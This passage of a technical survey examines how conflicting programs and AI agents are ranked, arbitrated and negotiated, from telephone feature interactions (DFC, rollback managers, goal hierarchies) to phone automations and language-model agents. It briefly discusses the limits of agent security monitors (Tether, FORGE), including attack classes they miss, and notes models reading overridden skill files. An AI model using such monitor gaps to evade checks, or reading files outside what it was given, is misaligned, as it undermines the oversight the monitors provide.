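Tether's cautious assumptions can cause false alarms. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing information from the first, even if it doesn't. In tests on two sets of coding tasks, it blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. It stopped all the attacks in scope, but the scope excluded attacks that broke no rule about the flow of information and attacks involving databases or background services that it couldn't trace in detail.

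Palumbo and colleagues attach similar conditions to FORGE's guarantee. The monitor has to intercept every relevant action and receive accurate facts. Nothing guarantees that a model will translate a written policy into Datalog correctly, and the monitor would enforce an incorrect rule as reliably as a correct one.

Blocking an action also leaves the agent to choose its next step. On the airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, average success was 31 points higher than without FORGE, so the models often found an acceptable alternative. If a rule stops the delivery assistant from turning off Do Not Disturb at 14:20, the assistant might ask for a text message instead of a call. But it might also cancel the delivery, which the rule would also allow.

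## Priority schemes and where they fail

Zave's busy treatments, in which only the enabled treatment with the highest priority acts, show a priority scheme in its simplest form.

Suppose treatment B1 offers voice mail whenever condition E1 holds, and a developer adds B2, which forwards the call whenever E2 holds. Without priorities, as Zave points out, the developer would have to change B1's condition to "E1 and not E2". If B2 has the higher priority, the system skips B1 whenever E2 holds, and the developer doesn't have to change B1.

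A priority scheme saves more work as the number of treatments grows. Without priorities, adding a third treatment that overrides the first two would change their conditions to "E1 and not E2 and not E3" and "E2 and not E3". Developers would have to write n(n − 1)/2 exceptions for n ranked treatments, or 190 for twenty, while a priority scheme needs only twenty numbers. Priorities also suit a phone, where the maker of a new program usually can't edit the programs already installed.

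### The delivery during the meeting, in both orders

Case 1 of the running example fits this scheme. The focus automation is enabled when a calendar event is in progress, and the delivery assistant is enabled when a courier is due. Suppose the courier is due between 14:20 and 14:30.

| Time | Conditions that hold | Do Not Disturb if the meeting ranks higher | If the courier ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
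| 14:00 | event | on | on |
| 14:20 | event, courier | on | off |
| 14:30 | event | on | on |

If the meeting ranks higher, the courier's call makes no sound, and the user may discover at 15:00 that the parcel has gone back to the depot. If the courier ranks higher, the assistant turns off Do Not Disturb for the whole phone for ten minutes, so any caller can interrupt the meeting during that time. In the earlier notation, the focus automation's property weakens from "always (event → dnd)" to "always (event and not courier → dnd)". Neither order satisfies both original properties, but either one lets the user predict what will be lost.

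To produce the last row of the table, the phone has to work out the highest-ranked enabled program again whenever a condition changes. Enabling conditions hold over a period, but the focus automation sends only one command, at 14:00. If the phone used the ranking only to accept or refuse commands, nothing would turn Do Not Disturb back on at 14:30.

### Features as boxes in a chain

Letting only one feature act is too restrictive when several should act on the same call. For example, Return Call records the number of an incoming call so that the subscriber can call back later, and voice mail can take a message when the subscriber doesn't want to be disturbed. If voice mail acts first, Return Call never records the number. *Ordering Features by Category* (Zimmer and Atlee, 2012) shows that both features work if Return Call acts first and then passes the call on.

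Zave and Michael Jackson based a whole telephone architecture on this kind of ordering. They called it Distributed Feature Composition (DFC) and conceived it in December 1996, according to the project's history, *Distributed Feature Composition*. Each feature is a separate program, or box, and the system links the boxes into a chain for each call:

1. Alice dials Bob's number, and her phone sends out a setup signal.
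2. A router looks up the features Alice subscribes to and adds their boxes one at a time, in order of precedence. Each box can pass the signal on, change it or end the call.
3. The network routes the call to Bob's address, and the router adds Bob's boxes in the same way.
4. The signal reaches Bob's phone, which rings. If he answers, the chain connects the two phones.

If one of Bob's boxes forwards the call to Carol, it changes the target address in the signal, and the router then adds Carol's boxes. No box needs information about its neighbors, and a box with nothing to do passes every signal along unchanged. Developers can therefore add or remove a feature without editing the others.

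A box's precedence depends on its position and on the direction the signal is traveling. The setup signal for an incoming call reaches the box nearest the network first. A busy signal from Bob's phone travels the other way, so it reaches the box nearest his phone first. If that box is B2, it can forward the call and keep the busy signal from reaching B1. Without that signal, B1 is not triggered, which has the same effect as "E1 and not E2".

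AT&T used DFC in CallVantage, its first public Internet calling service, which had 100,000 customers. The team delivered 11 advanced features in two months, according to the project's history. In *Experience with Component-Based Development of a Telecommunication Service*, Bond, Cheung and colleagues count 15 named features in the service and about 20 boxes in a typical call between two subscribers. They found very few bugs in the features themselves. Splitting the software into boxes slowed it at first, but it eventually performed about as well as the alternatives.

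The team later built AT&T's internal teleconferencing service, and an industry standard for Internet telephone software incorporated DFC. But Bond and colleagues describe DFC as "a radical and unpopular technology" within the industry, because it put modularity ahead of performance and existing standards.

CallVantage is good evidence that an ordered chain can work in a commercial product. But a single team wrote its features, analyzed their interactions during design and set their order. On a phone with programs from a dozen makers, nobody is responsible for analyzing how the programs interact or setting their order.

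### Finding an acceptable order

Choosing the order is a large task in itself. A set of n features has n! possible orders, so ten features already have 3,628,800. Zimmer and Atlee collected 352 telephone features and made the problem smaller by sorting 268 of them into 14 categories, such as blocking, redialing and delegating. They then had a program search for the best order of the categories, using two kinds of principle:

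- *Hard principles* must always hold. One is that the system ends any call to or from a number on a blocking list.
- *Soft principles* should hold where possible. One is that the system records every call, apart from blocked and delegated ones.

The best order violates no hard principle and as few soft principles as possible. For 12 categories, the program tested pairs of categories first, which reduced the number of full orders it had to examine from 12! (about 479 million) to 399. The program's chosen order closely matched one the researchers had worked out by hand.

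Zimmer and Atlee left the order within each category to human experts. Two features that forward the same call to different places have such similar goals that general principles can't determine which should come first. The conflict over Do Not Disturb at 14:20 is of this kind because both programs control when the phone may ring. Sometimes every order violates a hard principle, and the designers must then relax a principle or forbid the combination of features.

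### Quiet Time and selective forwarding

Even a carefully chosen order can be wrong for a particular call. The Quiet Time feature tells callers that the subscriber does not want to be disturbed, asks whether the call is urgent and disconnects those who say no. Selective Call Forwarding redirects calls from chosen callers. In one of Zave's cases, a subscriber sets up selective forwarding so that a certain call will get through, but Quiet Time acts first and disconnects the caller, who doesn't consider the call urgent enough.

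Putting selective forwarding first solves this, because the chosen caller gets through and everyone else still reaches Quiet Time. But another subscriber might forward clients' calls from the office to a cell phone while traveling and turn on Quiet Time for the night. With forwarding first, a client's call can ring the cell phone at 3 a.m. without anyone asking whether it is urgent. The first subscriber uses forwarding as an exception to Quiet Time, while the second uses it only to change where calls arrive, so one fixed order can't work for both.

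### A secretary or a borrowed office

Chained forwarding is harder, because no single order of the features is always right, even when the settings stay the same. In the case described earlier, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary, but not if Alice has borrowed Bob's office while he is away.

A priority list can't express this difference. *Secrets of Call Forwarding* (Zave, 1995) argued that such a list can specify only which features are active. The list can't handle a feature that applies twice to one call, as forwarding does here, or coordinate features that are active together. DFC, which came later, handles the repetition by adding boxes for each new address, but the system still needs a rule for whether Bob's forwarding should apply to Alice's calls.

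Zave explains that "call forwarding" covers two situations. In *follow-me* forwarding, Alice expects to be near Bob's phone and wants her calls to ring there, so Bob's number stands for a telephone. In *delegate* forwarding, Alice wants Bob to take her calls, so the number stands for a person. Bob's own forwarding should apply only in the second situation. The settings look identical because the standard feature stores only the number, not what it stands for.

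Zave therefore splits forwarding into separate features, and splits Do Not Disturb as well. *Do Not Ring* keeps a particular telephone quiet, while *Vacation Protection* stops calls meant for a particular person. The table shows what happens to a call to Alice that she has forwarded to Bob's number:

| Setting | Follow-me forwarding | Delegate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| Do Not Ring on Alice's number | goes through | goes through |
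| Vacation Protection on Alice's number | blocked | goes through |
| Do Not Ring on Bob's number | blocked | blocked |
| Vacation Protection on Bob's number | goes through | blocked |

The last row could apply when Alice is looking after Bob's house while he is on vacation. Her calls can ring there while his stay blocked. Zimmer and Atlee also recommend splitting call forwarding this way, so that each version can have its own place in the order. Zave's *Ideal Address Translation* later gave general rules for ordering features when a call passes through several addresses. These rules also allow new features to be added without changing old ones.

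The same approach could sometimes remove the conflict in Case 1. If the focus automation only has to keep the room quiet, and the delivery assistant only has to make sure the user notices the courier's call, the phone can vibrate. The two programs conflict partly because each uses a broad on-off setting to meet a narrower need.

### Other ways to rank programs

A fixed rank is only one way to decide which program has priority. Each of the alternatives needs different information:

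| Scheme | What the system has to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rank | one order for all programs | two makers both claim first place, or an unusual case gets the usual answer |
| Specificity | whether one rule's cases all fall within another's | the rules only overlap, so neither is more specific |
| Recency | when each command arrived | two programs keep restoring their own settings |
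| Safety class | which outcome is safer | two safety rules conflict |
| User choice | the user's answer, in advance or on the spot | answers about separate pairs form a cycle, or go out of date |
| Context | facts about the situation | a program's action changes the facts, which reverses the ranking |

Ranking rules by specificity suits exceptions to general features, which Zave lists as a common cause of interactions. A rule that lets a school's calls through during meetings is more specific than one that silences all calls during meetings, and should usually take priority. Specificity in this strict sense can't produce a cycle, because three sets of cases can't each lie wholly inside the next in a loop. But it doesn't resolve Case 1, where neither rule is more specific because some meetings take place when no courier is due and some couriers come when there is no meeting.

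Recency works for Amazon's universal commands because a person is present and gives the latest command. Between two programs, it is often the same as having no scheme, since the last one to act determines the setting either way. If each program regularly checks Do Not Disturb and restores its own value, the setting will keep switching on and off.

Android's Do Not Disturb rule, under which the most restrictive setting applies, is a kind of safety class. Safety classes are hard to apply when two rules both protect something, like the sprinkler and leak-detector apps in the study by Celik and colleagues. Whether a restriction is useful may also depend on its purpose. Zave would block a call if a screened number appears anywhere on its route, for instance when a child calls a friend whose phone forwards to that number. Parents who only wanted to avoid charges would have no reason to block this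 call, because the friend's parents would pay for the forwarded part.

Zave thought it unreasonable to resolve conflicts by asking subscribers questions that telecommunications experts couldn't answer. People can probably describe their situation more easily than they can rank programs. For example, "I'm waiting for medicine" is simpler to say than "the delivery assistant should override the focus automation but not the sleep schedule". The system then needs context to turn the description into a ranking.

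Making priority depend on context can help distinguish between situations, but it can also create a loop. Suppose a phone gives a delivery assistant priority over a focus automation only while calls are silenced. The assistant turns Do Not Disturb off, so calls are no longer silenced and it loses priority. The focus automation then turns Do Not Disturb back on, the assistant regains priority, and the cycle repeats.

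Combining sensible rules can also produce a cycle. Imagine three programs that set a phone's ringer volume during a late online meeting. The focus automation sets it to silent, the sleep schedule to low, and the delivery assistant to loud. The phone normally applies the quieter of two settings, but the user has made one exception, that the delivery assistant overrides the focus automation. So silent overrides low, low overrides loud, and loud overrides silent. The result depends on which pair the phone compares first:

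| First comparison | Winner | Then compared with | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| silent and low | silent | loud | loud |
| low and loud | low | silent | silent |
| loud and silent | loud | low | low |

A designer can prevent cycles in the ranking by requiring a single order for all three programs, or by checking for a cycle whenever the user adds an exception. Neither method helps if the makers of the programs each set their own exceptions and nobody sees them all. Some run-time managers, covered in the next section, apply precedence only after undoing a conflicting step, but they also need a ranking without cycles.

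### Skills with the same name

Makers of coding agents have had to choose a priority rule for skills. A project can contain a skill with the same name as one in the user's personal folder. According to Yan and colleagues, who cite the agents' documentation, four agents handle this in three different ways:

| Agent | When a project skill and a personal skill have the same name |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | the personal skill overrides the project skill |
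| Gemini CLI | the project skill comes first |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | the project skill comes first |
| Codex | the agent lists both |

The implementation guide for the skill format calls the project-first rule the universal convention, although two of the four agents don't follow it. In Claude Code, skills that an organization manages centrally override both personal and project skills.

There are reasonable arguments for either order. The project's skill can go first because it is more specific, since a team wrote it for that code. Putting the personal copy first respects the user's own choice and prevents a downloaded project from replacing a skill the user trusts, but the personal copy can then override a team's safety rule. Suppose a project's "checkpoint" skill forbids changes to git, and a developer has a personal "checkpoint" skill that records unfinished work in git. The project's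 ban would apply in Gemini CLI but not in Claude Code, and in Codex the model would choose between the two skills. A team whose members use different agents could therefore get different behavior from the same files.

These rules also rank skills only when they share a name. If the developer's skill were called "save-progress", none of the rules would rank it against the project's skill, even though the two do the same job. And an override doesn't fully remove the lower-ranked skill, since models in the tests described earlier sometimes found and read the overridden files.

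### A language model as the arbiter

When Codex lists both skills, a language model chooses between them. A phone could also use a model to settle conflicts over Do Not Disturb. In 1995, Zave objected to a similar proposal, in which programs would negotiate at the start of a call. She saw this as just another way to implement features, which gave no new insight into how they should behave. A language model can at least take into account facts that no designer listed in advance, such as a message's mention of medicine, but it may not apply priorities consistently.

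Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants that serve several people at once. In one test, simulated employees with authority levels from 1 to 10 give conflicting instructions, and the higher level should prevail. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to new model development while an engineer asks to continue. The model receives all the requests at once, chooses which to accept, then carries them out. Yang and colleagues scored the choice by F1, the combination of precision and recall used in the smart-home study, here on a scale of 100. They checked the execution against simple requirements, such as a report's length.

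The best model at choosing requests, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 97.3. Execution was usually worse when the requests conflicted:

| Model | Choice of requests (F1) | Execution without conflict | Execution with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 83.1 | 86% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.1 | 64% | 50% |

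Newer GPT versions weren't always better at choosing requests. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5, GPT-5.2 only 57.1, GPT-5.4 74.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol 96.9. GPT-5.2 often left out requests it should have accepted. If a phone's maker updated the arbiter's model, the same conflict could have a different outcome even though the priorities hadn't changed.

Conflicts explain only part of the drop in execution. The researchers reran the conflict tests on four models with a single high-authority user and no competing requests. Qwen3-30B scored 11.0 points higher and GPT-4o-mini 5.8 points higher, while GPT-5.2 barely changed and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 7.1 points lower. For the last two, the drop may have occurred because the tasks in the conflict tests were harder.

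Stating the priorities more clearly did not reliably help either. Adding a verified list of everyone's authority and an explicit procedure for conflicts improved Qwen3-30B's results by 7.3 points but worsened Claude-Sonnet-4.5's by 5.8 points. The other two models showed no clear change. Similarly, in the tests of paired skills, an instruction that gave one skill priority had little effect.

Models may also rely on cues outside the stated ranking. In another test, the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the instructions tied authority to responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's score fell from 70.3% to 63.6%. A model that arbitrates between programs might similarly favor one with an important-sounding name.

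Yang and colleagues' simulated people have separate interests, and their authority levels determine the correct answer, but the focus automation and the delivery assistant serve the same person and have no such levels. Sharing one user should make arbitration easier in one respect. When the researchers replaced the participants in a meeting-scheduling test with one organizer who had all their calendars, success rose by 15 to 32 points, depending on the model and on how the calendar information arrived.

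It is also harder in another respect, because there may be no ranking to apply. The instruction test measures whether a model follows a stated order, not whether it can work out a sensible one. Yang and colleagues say their fixed hierarchy is a feature of the test, not a recommendation. In real use, they would derive authority from explicit policies on matters such as ownership and consent, and let users contest decisions. To settle the conflict at 14:20, an arbiter would need to know what is in the parcel and how much an interruption would matter, but the two programs' requests include neither.

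## Run-time managers and negotiation between features

A ranking takes effect only when some component applies it while the programs run. In a telephone network, the feature manager does this by monitoring events, detecting conflicts between features and deciding which may act. Some researchers tried letting the features negotiate instead of deciding centrally. Like the arbiter, both approaches have little information about what each program is for.

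### Why detection moved into the network

Experienced designers once found feature interactions by hand, according to Reiff-Marganiec's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (Glasgow, 2002). This worked while there were few features and most came from the company that had built the telephone switch. Deregulation then brought in competing suppliers who kept their specifications private, and an operator might first encounter a new feature when it was already running. The switches' software was badly documented and so fragile that engineers preferred not to change it. They could still rely on its outward behavior, meaning which messages produce which responses.

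A manager inside the network works with the real features instead of a model of them, and it automatically covers features added later. Calder and colleagues point out that the main drawback is extra processing during live calls.

The international standard for intelligent networks already included a crude feature manager. It could stop two features from being active in the same part of a call, but the standard left the method of arbitrating between them "for further study".

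### Where a manager gets its information

Calder and colleagues sort the proposals by the source of the manager's information:

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tables prepared in advance | Cain's manager passes an event only to features that its tables list as compatible | somebody has to describe every new feature |
| Behavior recorded in a test environment | Tsang and Magill run each feature alone and store a "signature" of what it does | the network must store the recordings, and features at the far end of a call are missing from them |
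| Messages observed live | Marples and Magill's manager starts with no information about the features | the manager sees messages but not purposes |

Recording also works for an old, undocumented switch, because the manager can treat the whole switch as one more feature and observe it from outside.

Tables for pairs of features grow quadratically with the number of features, although Calder and colleagues write that they grow exponentially. A table for 100 features needs 4,950 entries, and one for 200 features needs 19,900. Growth would be exponential only if the table had to cover groups of every size. A phone with twenty programs needs only 190 entries, which are easy to store and search, but the makers of those programs would still have to supply the information.

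### Trying the responses and rolling back

Marples and Magill built their manager on DESK, a laboratory telephone system in which one central point sees every message. They put each feature in a wrapper, or "cocoon", that can save the feature's state and restore it later, so the features themselves need no changes. Reiff-Marganiec describes the procedure in detail. With call waiting and call forwarding on busy, it would go roughly like this:

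1. A second call arrives on a busy line. The manager tells every cocoon to save its feature's state, then sends the event to all the features.
2. Call waiting responds with a tone, and forwarding responds with a new destination. Two responses to one event indicate a possible interaction.
3. The manager holds both responses back. It takes one of them, the tone, and feeds it to the features as if it were a new event, in case it triggers anything else. It continues until no feature responds.
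4. The manager has now worked out one possible course for the call. It rolls the features back to their saved states and tries the forwarding first.
5. When it has tried all the possibilities, it has a tree in which each branch is one possible course.
6. It commits one branch by sending the messages on that branch to the telephones and moving the features to the matching states.

Nobody on the telephone hears anything until step 6. The method detects cases where several features respond to one event and cases where one feature's response triggers another. It doesn't cover missed triggers, because a feature that never receives its event sends no response for the manager to detect.

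Accounts differ on how the manager chooses the branch. Calder and colleagues describe a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec's thesis mentions this too, but also gives a fuller description in which a human operator picks the branch and the system stores the choice for next time. In either case, the method was better at detecting interactions than at resolving them.

### General rules for choosing a branch

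Reiff-Marganiec set out to automate the choice without requiring information about particular features. An engineer studies some example features off-line and writes general rules about messages, which the manager then applies to any feature. One rule rejects a tone or announcement that comes after the user has hung up, unless the user has picked up again. Such rules are possible because telephones use a small, stable set of messages, and new features must use them too.

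The thesis's main example has four features. A subscriber dials some digits, and three of the features respond:

- Teenline, which requires a PIN for outgoing calls at certain hours, announces that the PIN is wrong.
- Reverse Charging tells the billing system to charge the person called.
- Split Billing tells it to divide the cost.

The fourth feature, which screens incoming calls, does nothing. The manager tries every combination of features and every order of their responses. Applying the rules in the recommended order then narrows the choice:

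| Step | Branches left |
|---|---|
| Try everything | 30 |
| Remove duplicates | 15 |
| Reject branches with both billing instructions | 7 |
| Keep those in which the most features act | 4 |
| Prefer the higher-ranked features (here, Reverse Charging over Split Billing) | 2 |
| Take the first | 1 |

The order of the steps matters. When Reiff-Marganiec applied a weighted ranking to the full set before rejecting contradictions, every remaining branch contained both billing instructions. The last step always takes the first branch rather than a random one, so that the subscriber gets the same behavior on every call.

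The result also shows that the rules take little account of what features are for. The chosen branch announces a wrong PIN and arranges billing for a call that presumably won't take place. It scores well because two features acted, regardless of whether the second served any purpose.

The number of branches grows quickly. Three features with one response each give 15 distinct branches, and five would give 325. Reiff-Marganiec reduced the work by checking the rules while building the tree and abandoning a branch as soon as it broke one. This saved no time in the four-feature example but was about 17 times as fast in a case with seven features.

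### What the rollback method would miss on a phone

Suppose a phone had such a manager. If the meeting and the courier's delivery window both began at 14:00, the same clock tick would trigger the focus automation to turn Do Not Disturb on and the delivery assistant to turn it off, and the manager would detect the conflict. In the running example, however, the courier is due at 14:20. The focus automation acted twenty minutes earlier, so only the delivery assistant responds at 14:20. The manager would find no interaction and would let the assistant turn Do Not Disturb off.

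The method misses this because it examines only one event and its immediate consequences, and it treats a committed decision as final. That works better for a telephone call than for a setting that should hold for an hour. A phone's manager would also need to record which program still depends on a setting, much as the home manager by Wilson and colleagues had devices reserve the temperature.

A run-time manager is also limited when an interaction involves someone else's device. In a public telephone network, each end of a call has its own controller, which can't inspect or reset features at the other end. Reiff-Marganiec extended the method to such networks, but found that a manager there would miss the simple two-line forwarding loop, which a single central controller would detect. A manager on a phone would likewise be unable to inspect or reset features in the courier's own software.

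Agents raise further difficulties that telephone features did not:

- Each trial requires a response from a language model, which takes time and costs money, and there may be dozens of trials.
- An agent may respond differently when the manager repeats an event. DESK's way of restoring states, by copying a feature or replaying old messages to it, assumes that the same messages lead to the same state. Copying the agent's saved conversation would probably be safer than replaying it.
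- An agent may need an answer from outside before it can continue. The manager can hold back a message to the courier during a trial, but then it has to guess the reply.

### Agents that negotiate over goals

A manager that has access only to messages can choose among the responses the features offer, but it can't suggest a different one. In the 1990s, Griffeth and Velthuijsen's *A Negotiation Protocol for a Telecommunications Service Provisioning Environment* proposed software agents that could suggest alternatives. These agents followed fixed rules and had no language model. Each agent represented a user or company and held a list of what that party would accept.

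The simplest example is the conflict between caller-number display and an unlisted number. If the caller objects only to giving out the number, and the recipient only wants to know who is calling, the network can satisfy both by showing the caller's name, which neither feature offers.

An agent finds such alternatives using a *goal hierarchy*, a tree with the network's basic operations at the bottom and the purposes they can serve above them. For instance, the goal "Oscar talks to Fay" has several operations below it, such as connecting Oscar's telephone to Fay's, connecting it to another telephone where Fay is, or asking Oscar for a code and then connecting him. Each party marks goals as acceptable or unacceptable, or leaves them unmarked.

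Suppose Fay has forwarded her calls to Kim's line, and Kim requires callers to enter a code:

1. Oscar's agent proposes a call between Oscar and Fay.
2. Fay's agent has no mark for that goal as a whole, so it looks further down the tree. It proposes connecting Oscar to Kim's line.
3. Kim's agent can't accept a connection without a code. It looks up the tree to infer what the proposal is for, finds "Oscar talks to Fay", and searches for another way to achieve it. It proposes that Oscar enter the code first.
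4. Oscar's agent accepts.

The call may still fail after the agents agree, because Oscar may not know Kim's code. If Kim only wants to avoid unwanted callers and doesn't mind who uses the line, dropping the code for Fay's calls would be better. The agents can reach that outcome only if Kim's marks reflect the reason for the code.

Griffeth and Velthuijsen distinguish three ways to organize the exchange:

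| Method | Who handles the proposals | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | the agents send them to each other | proposals and counterproposals may never end |
| Indirect | a negotiator passes them on and monitors progress | agreement still depends on what the agents offer |
| Arbitrated | an arbitrator receives everyone's full preferences and decides | the parties must reveal their preferences |

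They chose indirect negotiation, mainly because competing companies would not want to share their preferences. They report that their procedure finds an agreement that achieves the caller's goal whenever one exists. If none exists, someone has to relax a constraint. They left open how to decide who, and how to deal with agents that try to take advantage of others.

Unlike the rollback method, negotiation happens before any operation runs, so a failed negotiation leaves nothing to undo. In Case 1, the hierarchy could put "the user notices the courier" above both ringing and vibrating, and the delivery assistant's agent could then offer vibration. But somebody would have to add vibration to the hierarchy in advance. A language model could perhaps think of that option itself, which would remove one of the main burdens of the original method.

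The protocol is less helpful with conflicts among one person's preferences. The agents can detect these, but Griffeth and Velthuijsen leave the user to resolve them. Case 1 is such a conflict if one agent represents the phone's owner. It becomes a negotiation only if each program has its own agent, and those agents would then be bargaining over the same person's interests.

### A shared blackboard and scores for goals

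The telephone equipment maker Mitel used a simpler form of negotiation. *Feature-Interaction Visualisation and Resolution in an Agent Environment* (Buhr, Amyot and colleagues, 1998) describes a method in which agents write their intentions to a shared data space, the *blackboard*, instead of sending one another proposals, so no agent needs a list of the others. Agents can read and change one another's intentions there until they arrive at a common goal. A related patent application, *Feature interaction resolution using fuzzy rules* (Ahmer, Gray and colleagues, 2003), describes events and requests for events as entries in such a space, where the system can match them and detect conflicts.

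A later version, described by Calder and colleagues, adds scores. Each agent scores the desirability of a goal from 0 to 100 and adjusts its scores during the call in response to other agents' scores. If a conflict remains, the system carries out the event with the highest score.

On a phone, the delivery assistant might score "ring for the courier" at 90 when the parcel is medicine and at 20 when it is printer paper. Scores are more flexible than a fixed rank, but they are comparable only if all the agents' makers use the scale the same way, and each maker has a reason to score its own goals at 100. A company that supplies all the agents can enforce a common scale. On a phone with agents from a dozen suppliers, the operating system's maker or the user would have to correct the scores.

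### What reached customers

Calder and colleagues could name only two industrial implementations: Mitel's MediaPath product, which used the blackboard, and Touring Machine, a multimedia communication platform from Bellcore on which Griffeth and Velthuijsen's agents ran. One Touring Machine feature redirected calls to the telephone nearest the user, who wore a badge that reported which room they were in.

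There is little published evidence that these approaches succeeded. The review found no conclusive report on negotiation in Touring Machine. It treats MediaPath's use of the blackboard as a sign of success, but lists no experimental results. A company's decision to sell a product suggests that the method was workable, but doesn't show how many conflicts it handled or whether customers liked the outcomes. The feature managers were mostly academic prototypes, and DESK was the closest to a real system.

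Kolberg and Magill (2002) blame researchers for neglecting business issues, since many methods needed detailed knowledge of every service. Calder and colleagues speculate that designers had managed to handle the interactions that came up before release, and that changing the network's architecture cost too much. Mitel could avoid part of that cost because it made private office exchanges, where one company supplies the whole system. A phone's operating system resembles an office exchange more than a public network in that respect.

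### Ending the call, and what corresponds to it

Many run-time methods dealt with a conflict by ending the call. Calder and colleagues defend this on the grounds that ending a call will at most annoy the people on the line, while a complicated search for a better outcome takes time and may still confuse them. This argument is sound for ordinary calls, since users can dial again, but not for a call to an ambulance, where even a short interruption can do harm.

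The equivalent on a phone would be to cancel both programs' actions and return to the earlier state. The cost of this varies greatly:

| Action | Fallback | What the fallback can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Change the screen brightness | restore the old value | almost nothing |
| Turn Do Not Disturb on or off | restore the old value | a missed courier or an interrupted meeting |
| Add a private calendar entry | delete it | plans that another program has already based on it |
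| Move a meeting with guests | move it back | the guests' own rearrangements |
| Send a message | send a correction | the recipient has read it |
| Make a payment | ask for a refund | delay, fees or a refusal |

In the upper rows, as in a telephone call, the device controls everything the action changed. In the lower rows, the action has affected somebody else. Reiff-Marganiec assumes that features have no side effects beyond a few known variables, such as whether a line is busy. Messages and payments break that assumption, so a manager would have to stop them before they leave the device. How far a system can reverse an agent's writes afterward depends on its undo methods.

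Delaying an action is therefore the closest thing to a low-harm fallback for messages and payments. A manager could reasonably change the brightness at once and resolve any conflict later, but delay a payment until it has checked for conflicts. Delay can also cause harm, because if the manager holds back a message telling a courier "I'm at home, please ring", the courier may leave before it is sent.

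### Language-model agents bargaining over a power grid

At least one study has measured how language-model agents negotiate over shared equipment. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) simulated a local power grid with two diesel generators, two batteries and three solar units. Two agents, both using Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had to agree on the output of each device. The cost agent's goal was cheap electricity, and the resilience agent's goal was to save fuel and keep the batteries charged.

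All the tests used the same evening hour, when grid power was expensive. The researchers set the batteries to half full, because the resilience agent would otherwise have had them fully charged and had nothing to ask for. The agents' ideal settings were far apart:

| | Diesel output | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | 0.6 MW | discharge at 0.3375 MW |
| Resilience agent | 0 | charge at 0.3375 MW |
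| Midpoint | 0.3 MW | idle |

The study compared three protocols, each with a limit of ten rounds. In *bilateral negotiation*, the agents exchange offers directly. In *structured mediation*, a third agent collects the proposals and suggests compromises. In the *procedural* version, an ordinary program does the mediator's job with a formula:

c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two agents' current proposals, c is the new compromise, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that start at 1. In later rounds, an agent's weight is the distance from its first proposal to the previous compromise, divided by the distance from its current proposal to that compromise, so an agent that halves its distance doubles its weight.

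The formula rewards selective concessions. If both agents move straight toward the midpoint, the compromise stays where it is, because the weight they gain exactly offsets the movement. If the cost agent instead concedes only on diesel, going down to 0.3 MW, while the resilience agent doesn't move, the cost agent's weight rises to about 1.33. The new compromise is 0.17 MW of diesel and 0.05 MW of battery discharge, so the cost agent has gained on the batteries by conceding on the diesel.

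Most real outcomes followed this pattern, with little diesel and a modest discharge. One software tool calculated each agent's ideal settings, and another calculated its next proposal. The language model chose how flexible to be and wrote the messages. Its instructions included a warning that an agent that failed to agree within ten rounds would not be considered in future.

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each protocol and scored the results from 0 (the agent's worst outcome) to 1 (its best):

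| Protocol | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Structured mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Procedural | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint, without negotiation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both agents did better than the midpoint under every protocol, although the cost agent barely gained from mediation. Bilateral negotiation came closest to outcomes in which neither agent could improve without hurting the other, but its results varied most from trial to trial. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results steadier and fairer but less efficient. The agents' average results don't show the gain in fairness, since they differ by 0.12 with the mediator and by 0.07 with each of the other protocols. The conclusion is based on individual trials, and unfair results that favor different agents can cancel out in an average.

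The paper follows one trial of each protocol round by round. Direct negotiation took five rounds and mediation took nine. The procedural version reached no agreement in ten rounds, because the resilience agent became less and less flexible and refused to let the batteries discharge. The program then imposed its last compromise. A system of this kind therefore still needs a default, as the telephone managers did.

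For a personal device, the study is evidence that two language-model agents can follow a bargaining protocol and reach a better agreement than meeting halfway, without revealing their full objectives. Like the telephone negotiators, they agree before any equipment changes its output.

Averaging can work for power output, which can take any value between two extremes, but not for Do Not Disturb, which is either on or off. It doesn't help with appointments either. If one agent wants 14:00 because the user is at home then, and another wants 16:00 because the courier is free, 15:00 may suit neither. Poudel and colleagues say their framework also supports non-numerical decisions, but they tested only numerical ones. A phone's agents could avoid the need to average by bargaining over several settings at once, for instance by keeping Do Not Disturb on but allowing calls from one number.

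The trials also used only one conflict, two agents and one model, with tools that could score every proposal. Agents from rival makers might exaggerate their needs or ignore the protocol, and no tool can calculate how much an interrupted meeting would bother the user. The variation between trials would also matter more on a phone, where the same conflict might be settled differently from one day to the next. The paper does not give the length of the negotiations, so it is unclear whether five rounds would finish before a waiting courier left.

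Two agents that work for the same person do not have the same reasons as rival companies to hide their objectives from each other. The focus automation and the delivery assistant could reach a sensible decision much sooner if the assistant disclosed that the parcel contains medicine, but the user may not want every program on the phone to have that information.

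## Locks, versions and undo for agents acting at the same time

The two agents can resolve the double booking at 14:30 without bargaining, because the afternoon has room for both the delivery and the meeting. They only have to avoid acting on outdated readings of the calendar. Database engineers developed methods for this decades ago, and several research groups have recently adapted them to agents.

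### Why the overlapping run is wrong

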